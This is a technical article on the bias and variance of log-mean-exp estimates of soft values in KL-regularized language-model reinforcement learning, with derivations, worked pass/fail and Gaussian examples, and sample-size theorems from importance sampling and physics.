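# Variance and bias in estimating exponentially averaged soft values from sampled continuations

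## What a soft value is and how it is estimated from samples

The soft value of a partial text is a number that summarizes the rewards of all the ways a language model might finish it, with high rewards counting for more than low ones. Researchers use it in training and steering models because it determines how to change a model's output at each token to earn more reward without drifting far from the original model. Computing the soft value exactly would require averaging over every possible ending, which is infeasible, so in practice researchers sample some endings and average over those.

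### The objective and its solution

A language model takes a prompt, x, such as a maths problem, and produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The base model, π_ref, is the fixed model that the work starts from. A partial text, s, is the prompt plus the tokens produced so far, and a continuation is the rest of the response, sampled from the base model after s. A reward function scores the response with a number, r, only after the response is complete. Often r is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, but sometimes it comes from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer.

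Chasing reward alone tends to damage a model. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, give the usual reason for restraint: a model that strays too far from its starting point is likely to get worse at everything the reward does not measure. The standard remedy charges for the distance. For a new model π, which this literature calls a policy, the KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The KL-regularized objective subtracts it from the expected reward:

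J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The parameter β is a price. At β = 0.1, one unit of divergence costs a tenth of a point of reward.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is the base model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E[exp(r/β)]

The expectation is over the base model's responses. π⋆ is the tilted distribution, and Z, the partition function, is the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of a response with reward 1 over one with reward 0 by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

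The proof is short enough to give whole, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a compact version. Put the reward inside the logarithm, so that J(π) becomes −β times the average, over responses from π, of log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The denominator equals Z · π⋆(y). Pulling the constant Z out of the logarithm leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π⋆)

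Only the second term depends on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. So π⋆ is the unique best policy, with a score of β log Z, and any other policy scores lower by β times its divergence from π⋆. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer derivation of the same optimum, using a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities add up to one.

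This mathematics was already known. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the exponential form through control theory (Kappen in 2005, Todorov in 2007) and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (Ziebart in 2010), and remarks that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, wrote that they had not found the identity behind the proof in the literature on this kind of reinforcement learning, though they recognized it as the basic equation of variational inference in other notation.

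### Values of partial texts

The quantity β log Z belongs to the prompt, but nothing in its definition requires starting there. For any partial text s, the soft value is

V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) | s]

with the expectation over the base model's continuations of s. At the prompt this is β log Z. At a finished response there is nothing left to average over, and V is simply the reward.

The values of neighbouring partial texts give the next-token probabilities of the best policy. To see how, add up the tilted probabilities of all complete responses that begin with s. The sum is π_ref(s) · exp(V(s)/β)/Z, where π_ref(s) is the base model's probability of producing the tokens of s after the prompt. Do the same for s followed by one more token a, written sa, and divide the second sum by the first. Z cancels, and what remains is

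π⋆(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

A token gains probability if it raises the soft value and loses probability if it lowers it. Suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, and the soft values after them are 0.2 and 0.8. At β = 0.2, the difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of B by e³, about 20, which raises its probability to 0.69. The soft value before the choice is 0.2 · log(0.9e¹ + 0.1e⁴), or 0.41. This calculation uses the soft Bellman equation, which computes V(s) by taking the same log-of-average-exponential over the soft values after each possible next token instead of over the final rewards.

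Multiplying the rule along a whole response makes the intermediate values cancel, so sampling token by token gives the tilted distribution exactly. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves this for the case where the model's own choices fully determine the text. That condition fails when an agent calls a search engine. Reweighting whole transcripts by exp(r/β) would then also make favorable search results more likely for a given query, which no policy can do. In this case, the correct recursion takes an ordinary average over the tool's possible outputs and an exponential average over the model's own tokens.

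A soft value differs from the ordinary value in reinforcement learning, which is the plain mean reward of the continuations. Mudgal and colleagues steer generation with the plain mean, and they note that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the one for whole responses. The two kinds of value can differ widely. If one partial text's continuations all earn 0.5 and another's earn 0 or 1 with equal chance, both have a mean of 0.5, but at β = 0.1 the first has a soft value of 0.5 and the second 0.93. The second is higher because a policy that can still choose its tokens can steer towards the continuations that earn 1.

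### Sampling the average

The exact expectation runs over an astronomical number of texts. The obvious substitute is a sample: draw N continuations of s independently from the base model, score each one, average the exponentials, and take the logarithm. The result is the log-mean-exp estimate:

V̂(s) = β log[(exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_N/β)) / N]

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates each training prompt's soft value this way before training begins, with N = 8 and β = 1/2. The estimation parallelizes well and needs no gradients. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues also estimate each prompt's value once, in advance, by sampling from the base model. The average of the exponentials is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average, as Zhang shows.

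With a reward of 0 or 1, the estimate depends only on the fraction p̂ of sampled continuations that succeed:

V̂ = β log(1 − p̂ + p̂ · exp(1/β))

If two of eight sampled answers are correct and β = 1/2, the estimate V̂ is 0.48, compared with a plain mean of 0.25. If none are correct, V̂ is 0. With only one sample, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so V̂ equals the observed reward for any β.

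Computers need a small rearrangement. At β = 0.001, the setting that Brantley and colleagues use later, when they train the policy, a reward of 1 would require exp(1000), which overflows ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Subtracting the largest sampled reward m before exponentiating, and adding it back after the logarithm, avoids the problem:

V̂ = m + β log[(exp((r₁ − m)/β) + … + exp((r_N − m)/β)) / N]

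This works because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the soft value and does not change the tilted distribution. In the rearranged form, the largest exponential equals 1, so V̂ also lies between m − β log N and m.

Sampling new continuations at every partial text takes a lot of computation. The Llama model in the experiments of Cohen, Samanta and colleagues has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so sampling eight continuations for each candidate would mean generating over a million to choose one token. This is one reason some methods train a model to predict soft values.

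### From the mean to the maximum

The soft value moves between two familiar quantities as β changes. When β is large, r/β is small, the exponential is close to a straight line, and

V ≈ E[r] + Var(r)/(2β)

As β grows, the variance term shrinks toward zero and V approaches the mean reward. For small β, applying the rearrangement above to the exact expectation gives V = r_max + β log E[exp((r − r_max)/β)], where r_max is the highest attainable reward. As β shrinks, continuations below r_max contribute almost nothing to this expectation, so it approaches the probability of reaching r_max. That probability is fixed, so β times its logarithm goes to zero and V approaches r_max. Between these two limits, V never increases as β increases.

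A continuation is "attainable" here if the base model gives it a positive probability, however small. A standard language model gives every token a positive probability at every step, so every continuation is attainable. The corresponding limits of the log-mean-exp estimate are the mean of the sampled rewards and the highest reward in the sample.

Four sampled continuations with rewards 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 show the movement. Their mean is 0.4.

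| β | exp(r/β) for the four rewards | Average | Estimate V̂ | Best sample's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00, 1.02, 1.04, 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.407 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.00, 1.49, 2.23, 7.39 | 3.03 | 0.554 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 1.00, 54.6, 2,981, 4.85 × 10⁸ | 1.21 × 10⁸ | 0.931 | 99.999% |

At β = 10, all four samples count about equally and the estimate barely exceeds the mean. At β = 0.05, the sample with reward 1 almost entirely determines the estimate, and changing the reward of 0.4 to 0 would leave it the same to three decimals. The estimate is still 0.069 below 1 because dividing by N = 4 lowers it by 0.05 · log 4.

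Like the value, the tilted distribution depends on β. It is nearly the base model when β is large, and as β shrinks it concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, keeping their relative probabilities under the base model. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues point out that when the reward is for correctness, the best policy therefore in theory retains the full variety of the base model's correct answers instead of settling on one.

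### Importance weights

The exponentials in the table are importance weights. In general, someone who wants to know about one distribution but can only sample from another corrects each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, set this out for language models. If the samples come from some model q, the weight of a response y is

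w(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)

and the average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z. When q is the base model itself, the first and last factors cancel and the weight is exp(r/β). When q is the tilted distribution, every weight equals Z, and a single sample would reveal the partition function without error. Everything in between depends on how closely q resembles the target.

Dividing the same weights by their sum turns the sample into an approximation of the tilted distribution. We can then estimate any average under that distribution, or pick a single response at random with probability proportional to its weight. In the example at β = 0.5, the weighted mean of the four rewards is 0.709, which exceeds the soft value of 0.554 by 0.155. This difference is β times the KL divergence of the weighted sample from the unweighted one. The soft value is therefore the best policy's expected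 reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model.

### Conflicting notation

Notation varies enough between papers to cause mistakes, and β is the most dangerous case. Zhao and colleagues write exp(βr) for the weight and (1/β) log for the soft value, so their β is the inverse of the one used here. A β of 0.1 here is 10 in their notation, and a few high rewards dominate when our β is small, which is when theirs is large. Mudgal and colleagues also multiply the value by their parameter, which they call λ. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues divide by theirs, as we do, but call it τ, and they use "soft value" for the average exponential before the logarithm is taken, which here is exp(V/β). Zhang uses β as we do but measures the KL divergence from whichever recent version of the model generated the training data, so the reference changes during training. The formulas still hold for each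 version separately, with that version in place of π_ref.

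## The size of the error when the sample is large enough

The log-mean-exp estimate V̂ has two errors. It varies from one sample of N continuations to the next, and it is too low on average, so averaging many estimates would still underestimate the soft value. When N is large enough, a single property of the continuations determines the size of both errors.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

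Ẑ is the sample average of the exponentials, so V̂ = β log Ẑ. The base model generates every continuation in the sample, so each exponential has expectation Z. Their average Ẑ is therefore an unbiased estimate of Z for any N.

The logarithm upsets the balance. Suppose Ẑ is equally likely to be 50% too high or 50% too low. Then log Ẑ is either 0.41 too high or 0.69 too low, which averages to 0.14 too low. The general statement is Jensen's inequality, and here it takes one line. The graph of the logarithm lies below each of its tangents, so the tangent at Z gives

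log Ẑ ≤ log Z + (Ẑ − Z)/Z

Taking the expectation of both sides removes the last term, because the mean of Ẑ is Z. This leaves E[log Ẑ] ≤ log Z, and multiplying by β gives E[V̂] ≤ V. The two sides are equal only if every continuation earns the same reward.

In *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) make this argument about a training method in which the error persists and can do harm. They estimate log Z for each prompt from 24 base-model samples, freeze the estimate, and use it in the training target of every response to that prompt. Further training on the prompt therefore repeats the same error instead of averaging it away.

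### The leading bias and the variance

Let δ = Ẑ/Z − 1 be the relative error of the average. Its expectation is zero. Averaging N independent terms divides their variance by N, so the variance of δ is χ²/N, where

χ² = Var(exp(r/β)) / Z²

Dividing a continuation's weight by Z gives the ratio of its probability under the tilted distribution to its probability under the base model. The variance of that ratio is the chi-square divergence, χ², of the tilted distribution from the base model. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) shows that χ²/N is the exact mean squared error of the normalized average.

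The approximation enters with the logarithm. Taylor's formula gives

log(Ẑ/Z) = log(1 + δ) = δ − δ²/2 + δ³/3 − …

On taking expectations, the first term disappears and the second contributes −χ²/(2N). The remaining terms shrink at least as fast as 1/N². So

E[V̂] − V ≈ −βχ²/(2N)

For the scatter, δ alone is enough to leading order:

Var(V̂) ≈ β²χ²/N

*On the Asymptotics of Importance Weighted Variational Inference* (Cherief-Abdellatif, Douc and colleagues, 2025) gives the same expansion for a general importance-sampling estimate. Because the bias has this known form, the jackknife can estimate it and subtract it.

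Quadrupling the sample size halves the standard deviation and quarters the bias. The ratio of the bias to the standard deviation is ½√(χ²/N), so wherever these formulas are reliable, the bias is well under half the standard deviation, and noise is the larger error in a single estimate. In an average over thousands of prompts, the bias is the larger error because it remains after the noise cancels. The bias also doesn't cancel when one partial text is compared with another, because χ² differs between them.

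For large β, χ² is close to Var(r)/β², so the bias is about −Var(r)/(2βN). The soft value is then about the mean reward plus Var(r)/(2β), so the estimate is too low by about 1/N of the variance term on average. A sample's variance around its own mean, computed by dividing by N, underestimates the true variance by the same fraction on average, which is why statisticians divide by N − 1.

### A pass/fail example

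Take a partial text whose continuations succeed with probability 0.05, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. Let β = 0.5 and N = 8. Then exp(1/β) = e² = 7.389, and

Z = 1 + 0.05 × 6.389 = 1.3195, so V = 0.5 × log 1.3195 = 0.1386

The variance of the exponential is 0.05 × 0.95 × 6.389² = 1.939. Dividing by Z² gives χ² = 1.114. The formulas then give a bias of −0.5 × 1.114/16 = −0.0348 and a standard deviation of 0.187.

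Eight samples can contain only nine different numbers of successes, so the exact answer is easy to compute as well.

| Successes among 8 samples | Probability | Estimate V̂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 27.9% | 0.294 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0.477 |
| 3 or more | 0.6% | 0.611 or more |

The probability-weighted average of the estimates is 0.1101, so the exact bias is −0.0285. The exact standard deviation is 0.161. Both formulas give roughly the right magnitude but somewhat overestimate it. The estimate is also coarse, which the average doesn't show. It is 0 two times out of three, and no sample of eight can produce a value between 0 and 0.294, the range that contains the true value of 0.139.

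The agreement improves quickly with N:

| N | Average estimate | Exact bias | −βχ²/(2N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0500 | −0.0886 | −0.2784 |
| 4 | 0.0920 | −0.0466 | −0.0696 |
| 8 | 0.1101 | −0.0285 | −0.0348 |
| 32 | 0.1303 | −0.0083 | −0.0087 |

With one sample the estimate is just the observed reward, which averages 0.05, and the formula is wrong by a factor of three. At N = 8, most of the discrepancy comes from the terms of order 1/N², which are

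β [μ₃/(3N²) − 3χ⁴/(4N²)]

Here μ₃ is the average cube of the deviation of exp(r/β)/Z from 1. Including them changes the approximate bias from −0.0348 to −0.0294.

### When the expansion holds

Researchers have proved the 1/N law under progressively weaker conditions. Maddison, Lawson and colleagues (2017), in *Filtering Variational Objectives*, cover any positive unbiased estimate of Z, including those from sequential Monte Carlo. They show that the bias of its logarithm is half the relative variance plus a remainder, which they control through the sixth moment of the error. Domke and Sheldon (2018), in *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference*, treat the plain average of independent weights and assume only slightly more than finite variance. Both results also require the expectation of 1/Ẑ to stay finite as N grows, which rules out estimates that come too close to zero.

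Rewards between 0 and 1 always satisfy these conditions, since every exponential then lies between 1 and exp(1/β). With unbounded rewards, the 1/N formula for the error can fail. If the rewards have an exponential tail with mean m, the soft value is finite for β above m, but χ² is finite only for β above 2m, so the formula does not apply when β is between m and 2m.

Where the law holds in the limit, it is accurate only when N is large compared with χ². For rewards between 0 and 1, χ² can be as large as sinh²(1/(2β)), which is 1.4 at β = 0.5, 37 at β = 0.2 and about 5,500 at β = 0.1. A pass/fail reward reaches this maximum when the success probability is 1/(exp(1/β) + 1).

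Cheng and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every N, not only in the limit. They stop the Taylor series at the squared term and use the exact remainder, whose denominator involves an unknown point between Ẑ and Z. Every weight is at least some constant a, so the unknown point is also at least a. The size of the bias of log Ẑ is therefore at most σ²/(2Na²), where σ² is the variance of the exponential. With non-negative rewards, a = 1.

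The bound holds without conditions, but it is looser than the leading formula because it has a² in place of Z². In the pass/fail example it allows a bias in V̂ of 0.061, about twice the exact figure. At the paper's default settings of β = 0.2 and 24 samples, the same 5% success rate gives a bound of 4.3, which is uninformative because the soft value cannot exceed 1. The actual bias is a moderate −0.094. The leading formula gives −0.061, an underestimate, because χ² is 14.7, too close to N. Once N falls below χ², the formula no longer gives a useful estimate of the bias.

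### The matching lower bound on log Z

The same estimate is used to train generative models with hidden variables. The likelihood of a data point, which plays the role of Z, is an average over too many values of the hidden variables to enumerate. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, train such a model by maximizing the expected logarithm of an average of k importance weights. By Jensen's inequality, this quantity is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so raising it is a safe way to increase the likelihood.

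They also prove that the bound never loosens as k grows. The average of k weights equals the mean of the averages over all subsets of m of them. By Jensen's inequality, the expected logarithm of the average is therefore at least as large with k weights as with m. So extra samples never make the average estimate of a soft value worse, even when N is far too small for the Taylor expansion to apply.

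A second result limits errors in the other direction. Markov's inequality says that a positive quantity exceeds t times its mean with probability at most 1/t. Applied to Ẑ, it gives

P(V̂ > V + c) ≤ exp(−c/β)

At β = 0.1, the probability that an estimate is at least 0.5 too high is below 0.7%. No comparable limit applies to estimates that are too low, which can result when the sample misses high-reward continuations.

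Domke and Sheldon show that the gap, log Z − E[log Ẑ], equals the KL divergence between two distributions over lists of N continuations, for any N. In the first, all N continuations come from the base model, and one, chosen with probability proportional to its weight, is moved to the front. In the second, the first continuation comes from the tilted distribution and the others come from the base model. The gap is also at least as large as the KL divergence between the distribution of the chosen continuation alone and the tilted distribution.

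So the bias of the soft value estimate also limits how far weighted selection can diverge from the optimal policy. In the pass/fail example, the base model succeeds 5% of the time, weighted selection among eight samples 18%, and the optimal policy 28%. The divergence of weighted selection from the optimal policy is 0.024, below the limit of 0.0285/0.5 = 0.057 set by the bias.

### The 1/N law in physics

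Physicists had worked out the size of this bias before language models gave it a new use. A standard experiment pulls a folded RNA molecule open many times and records the work w that each pull takes. The Jarzynski equality relates these measurements to the free energy difference ΔF between the folded and unfolded states, even when the pulls are fast and wasteful:

E[exp(−w/T)] = exp(−ΔF/T)

Temperature T, in units of energy, corresponds to β, negative work to reward, and −ΔF to the soft value. The estimate of the free energy difference from N pulls is therefore biased upward for the same reason that V̂ is biased downward.

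Ritort (2006), in *Nonequilibrium fluctuations in small systems*, reviews the result that this bias falls as 1/N for large N, known as Woods formula, and warns that its behaviour at intermediate N is more complicated. Asban and Rahav (2018), in *Nonequilibrium free energy estimation conditioned on measurement outcomes*, give the large-N bias with its constant. In the notation here it is Tχ²/(2N), which is the soft-value formula with the opposite sign. They also note that with a single pull the bias equals the average dissipated work, which is the work in excess of ΔF. The counterpart for language models is the soft value minus the mean reward, which is 0.0886 in the first row of the table above.

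### Effective sample size

The formulas depend on χ², which nobody knows in advance. In practice, researchers compute an effective sample size from the sampled weights. This approximates the number of draws from the tilted distribution that would estimate an average as accurately as N weighted draws from the base model.

Let h be the quantity to average, such as the length of a response, and let μ be its mean under the tilted distribution π⋆. With direct draws, the variance of the estimate is Var(h)/N. With weighted draws, a first-order expansion gives

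(1/N) · E[(w/Z) · (h − μ)²]

where both expectations are under π⋆. If w were unrelated to (h − μ)², the expectation of the product would split into a product of expectations. The average of w/Z under π⋆ is 1 + χ², so the variance would be (1 + χ²) times that of direct draws, and

effective sample size ≈ N/(1 + χ²)

Replacing the unknown moments with sample averages gives the usual formula for the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² divided by the sum of squared weights. Elvira, Martino and Robert trace the derivation to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018). They found no published article containing the derivation's last step, only a blog post that one of them had written.

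The effective sample size (ESS) also gives an error bar for the soft value. Estimating χ² from the sampled weights turns the variance formula into β² · (1/ESS − 1/N). Martino, Elvira and Louzada (2016) show in *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* that the term in parentheses is the squared Euclidean distance between the normalized weights and equal weights.

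The effective sample size also fails here, because the weights can be equal either when the base model is close to the tilted distribution or when the sample missed everything that makes them different. In the pass/fail example, the approximation N/(1 + χ²) gives an effective sample size of 3.8. But two times in three, all eight sampled continuations fail. All eight weights are then 1, so the effective sample size is 8, the maximum, and the error bar has width zero around an estimate of 0. If one continuation succeeds, the effective sample size drops to 3.4, even though the sample now includes the kind of continuation it was missing.

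Elvira and colleagues illustrate this problem with a simple case in which the target and the sampling distribution are the same normal distribution, so all weights are equal and the effective sample size is N. They estimate the probability of landing in a region far out in the tails. The relative error grows without limit as the region moves further out, while the effective sample size stays at N.

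Their other objections concern the derivation. The formula always gives a value between 1 and N, but the quantity it approximates can be near zero when the estimate has infinite variance, or above N when the sampling distribution suits h especially well. The formula also ignores the bias of the weighted average, which matters at small N, and it does not detect duplicates. After resampling, all weights are equal and the formula gives N again, even if every sample is a copy of one original. In their tests with normal distributions, it was too high when the means differed but sometimes too low when the variances differed, so a low value does not prove that the estimate has failed either.

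The assumption that w is unrelated to (h − μ)² is especially doubtful here, because the reward determines the weight. If h is the reward itself, the first-order variance in the pass/fail example can be computed without that assumption. Eight weighted samples then have the same variance as 1.9 draws from the tilted distribution, half the number the usual approximation gives.

Several replacements exist. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) lists one divided by the largest normalized weight, which reacts most strongly to a single dominant sample. Sanz-Alonso proposes a measure based on the KL divergence for cases where χ² is infinite. It equals the perplexity of the weights, the exponential of their entropy. Martino and colleagues derive a whole family, including the square of the summed square roots of the normalized weights. On samples of eight from the example,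 these measures give:

| Measure | No success | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 1/(largest normalized weight) | 8.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Perplexity | 8.0 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Squared sum of square roots | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

These measures differ widely once a success appears in the sample. When none does, the weights are equal and every measure equals N, as Martino and colleagues require of any such measure. Elvira and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by the size of h before computing the measure. This takes the quantity of interest into account but still uses only the continuations in the sample.

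No function of the weights could do better, because eight failures from a text with a 5% chance of success give the same weights as eight failures from a text with no chance. For a pass/fail reward, a confidence limit on the success probability represents the uncertainty better. Eight failures rule out, at the 95% level, only success probabilities above 0.31. At β = 0.5, the soft value could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.55.

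## Rare high-reward continuations and the sample size they demand

The 1/N formulas for bias and variance no longer hold when N falls below χ², and the sampled weights may not show this. The estimate's behavior then depends on which continuations contribute most of the average and how often the base model produces them.

### The continuations that decide the average

Any set S of continuations contributes Σ_{y∈S} π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) to Z. By the definition of the tilted distribution, this sum equals Z · π⋆(S), so the fraction of Z that comes from S is the probability that the optimal policy produces a continuation in S. If the optimal policy does so 95% of the time, S contributes 95% of Z, however rarely the base model produces a continuation in S.

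A bell curve of rewards shows how far apart the two models can be. Suppose the rewards of the base model's continuations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let β = 0.1. Weighting the density by exp(10r) and completing the square gives

exp(−r²/2) · exp(10r) = e⁵⁰ · exp(−(r − 10)²/2)

Hence Z = e⁵⁰ and the soft value is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Under the tilted distribution, the rewards are again normal with standard deviation 1, but their mean is 10. Rewards between 8 and 12 contribute 95% of Z, yet the base model produces a reward above 10 only about once in 10²³ continuations. All but one in 3.5 million of its continuations have rewards below 5, and together these contribute less than one part in three million of Z. Rewards near 5 have almost no influence on the soft value, even though it equals 5.

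### Jarzynski's estimate

Physicists faced the same problem when they used the Jarzynski equality to compute free energies from repeated measurements of work. In *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values*, Jarzynski calls the runs an experimenter ordinarily sees "typical" and those that contribute most to the exponential average "dominant".

Jarzynski's example is a gas in a box with a piston at one end. Someone pulls the piston outward, doubling the length of the box, so fast that hardly any particle catches up with it. The work in a typical run is therefore close to zero. In the dominant runs, half the particles happen to start out chasing the piston at about twice its speed, hit it, and lose most of their energy. Reversed in time, such a run is a typical run of the opposite experiment, in which someone rams the piston into the gas and sends half the particles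 flying ahead of it. Jarzynski shows that, in general, the dominant runs of a process are the typical runs of the reverse process, reversed in time. If the switch between two states is instantaneous, nothing has time to move, so the dominant samples from one distribution are simply the typical samples of the other. The base model and the tilted distribution are related in this way.

From this he gets a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the number of samples. Write ρ for a continuation's weight relative to the average weight:

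ρ = exp(r/β)/Z = π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)

The probability that the base model samples a typical continuation of π⋆ is the sum of π⋆(y)/ρ(y) over all such continuations. Together they have nearly all the probability under π⋆, and for each of them log ρ is close to its mean under π⋆, which is KL(π⋆‖π_ref). The sum is therefore roughly exp(−KL), and it takes about exp(KL) samples to draw one typical continuation. In the bell-curve example, log ρ = 10r − 50 averages 50 under the tilted distribution, so this takes about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, samples.

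The soft value is the optimal policy's mean reward minus β times this divergence, so KL(π⋆‖π_ref) equals (E_π⋆[r] − V)/β. The reverse divergence, (V − E[r])/β, where E[r] is the base model's mean reward, does not determine the sample size. In the piston example, ramming the piston in wastes far more work than pulling it out, yet the exponential average for ramming converges with far fewer runs. The runs that dominate this average need only have all n particles start in the half of the box that the piston does not sweep, which happens once in 2ⁿ runs.

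For the bell curve, the divergence of π⋆ from π_ref and the reverse divergence are both 50, but they differ for a pass/fail reward. With a 5% success rate and β = 0.1, the divergence of π⋆ from π_ref gives exp(2.99), or about 20 samples, which is the average number needed to see one success. The reverse divergence would give about 670.

### The exp(KL) theorem

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, turned this kind of estimate into a theorem with explicit error terms. Let KL stand for KL(π⋆‖π_ref), and let P⋆ denote probability under the tilted distribution. For any t ≥ 0, a sample of N = exp(KL + t) continuations is sufficient in the sense that

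E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 · √P⋆(log ρ > KL + t/2)

A sample of N = exp(KL − t) is insufficient in the sense that, for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(Ẑ/Z ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P⋆(log ρ ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ)

Each bound has one term that shrinks as t grows and another that depends on how tightly log ρ clusters around its mean. If log ρ clusters tightly, a sample somewhat larger than exp(KL) gives a good estimate of Z, and a somewhat smaller one almost always gives an estimate that is far too low.

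Both proofs cut the weights off at some level a. For sufficiency, a = exp(KL + t/2). Continuations drawn from the tilted distribution rarely have weights above a, so discarding those that do loses little of the average. The rest have a mean squared ρ of at most a, so their sample average has a standard deviation of at most √(a/N) = e^(−t/4). For insufficiency, a = exp(KL − t/2). By Markov's inequality, the weight of one base-model sample exceeds a with probability at most 1/a, so the chance that any of the N weights does is at most N/a = e^(−t/2). If none does, the estimate includes only contributions from the part of Z below a, which is small.

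Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, restate the theorem for rare-event simulation and note that the square root is unnecessary when only the plain average of the weights matters, as with Ẑ. This sharpens the numbers for the bell curve, where log ρ is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 under the tilted distribution. For t = 40, Ẑ has less than a 5% chance of reaching half of Z with e¹⁰ (about 22,000) samples, and its average relative error is below 5% with e⁹⁰ (about 10³⁹) samples.

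Those two sample sizes differ by a factor of nearly 10³⁵, so "about exp(KL)" means only that the exponent is about KL. The exponent is uncertain by a few multiples of 1/β, which is the standard deviation of log ρ, while KL is 1/(2β²). One standard deviation is therefore 20% of KL at β = 0.1 and 2% at β = 0.01.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, close this gap for sequences of increasingly hard problems. They prove that Ẑ/Z converges to 1 if and only if ρ/N converges to 0 for a continuation drawn from the tilted distribution. Here ρ/N is the amount that one such continuation adds to Ẑ/Z when sampled. The estimate is therefore reliable when no single typical continuation of the optimal policy could noticeably change it.

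For the bell curve with shrinking β, their result requires N = exp(KL + t) with t growing faster than 1/β, so exactly exp(KL) samples are too few. At that size, half the probability in the tilted distribution is on continuations that would each add more than Z to the estimate. A sample usually contains none of them, so the estimate includes only the other half of Z. This hardly affects the soft value, because halving Z lowers V by β log 2, or 0.07 in the example. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for large physical systems. At the threshold itself, log Ẑ divided by the size of the system still converges to the correct limit, although they cannot guarantee that Ẑ/Z converges to 1.

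The threshold is sharpest when log ρ doesn't vary. Li and colleagues work out this case for direct sampling of an event with probability p, where ρ = 1/p on every success and the critical sample size is 1/p. A pass/fail reward approaches this case when β is small enough that successes supply nearly all of Z.

The threshold can also be misleading. When β = 0.1 and the success probability is 1/(e¹⁰ + 1), about one in 22,000, χ² is at its maximum for this β and the optimal policy succeeds exactly half the time. KL is 4.3, so the threshold is about 74 samples, but 74 samples will almost never contain a success. Under the tilted distribution, log ρ is either −0.7 or 9.3, never near its mean, so the theorem's second term is large and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for 74 samples.

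When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, KL is at most 1/β, so at β = 0.1 the sample-size threshold exp(KL) is at most about 22,000. The threshold can be extremely large only if rewards range over many multiples of β.

### Why small mean squared error takes more samples

The mean squared error of Ẑ/Z is exactly χ²/N, so keeping it small requires N to be well above χ². For the bell curve, 1 + χ² = exp(1/β²), which is the square of exp(KL):

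| β | Soft value | Mean reward under π⋆ | exp(KL) | 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 | 270,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

Halving β raises both requirements to the fourth power.

In the two columns on the right, the KL threshold is the sample size, to within the uncertainty in the exponent, at which a single estimate of Z will probably be close, and the χ² requirement is the size at which the expected squared error is small. They differ because squaring the weights gives more influence to higher rewards. At β = 0.1, the mean of exp(2r/β) depends on rewards near 20, which are ten standard deviations above what even the optimal policy typically receives. These rewards inflate the mean squared error even if they are never sampled, so Sanz-Alonso treats a small mean squared error as sufficient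 but not necessary for success.

By Jensen's inequality, exp(KL) never exceeds 1 + χ², but the gap between them can be infinite. For exponentially distributed rewards with mean m, χ² is infinite at β = 1.5m, but KL is only 0.9. The spread of log ρ is large compared with this KL, so exp(KL) ≈ 2.5 does not indicate how many samples are enough. The sharper form of the sufficiency bound still guarantees an average relative error below 10% with about 220,000 samples. However, as Li and colleagues remark, the theorem's bound shrinks only as N^(−1/4), whereas the error of ordinary averages shrinks as N^(−1/2).

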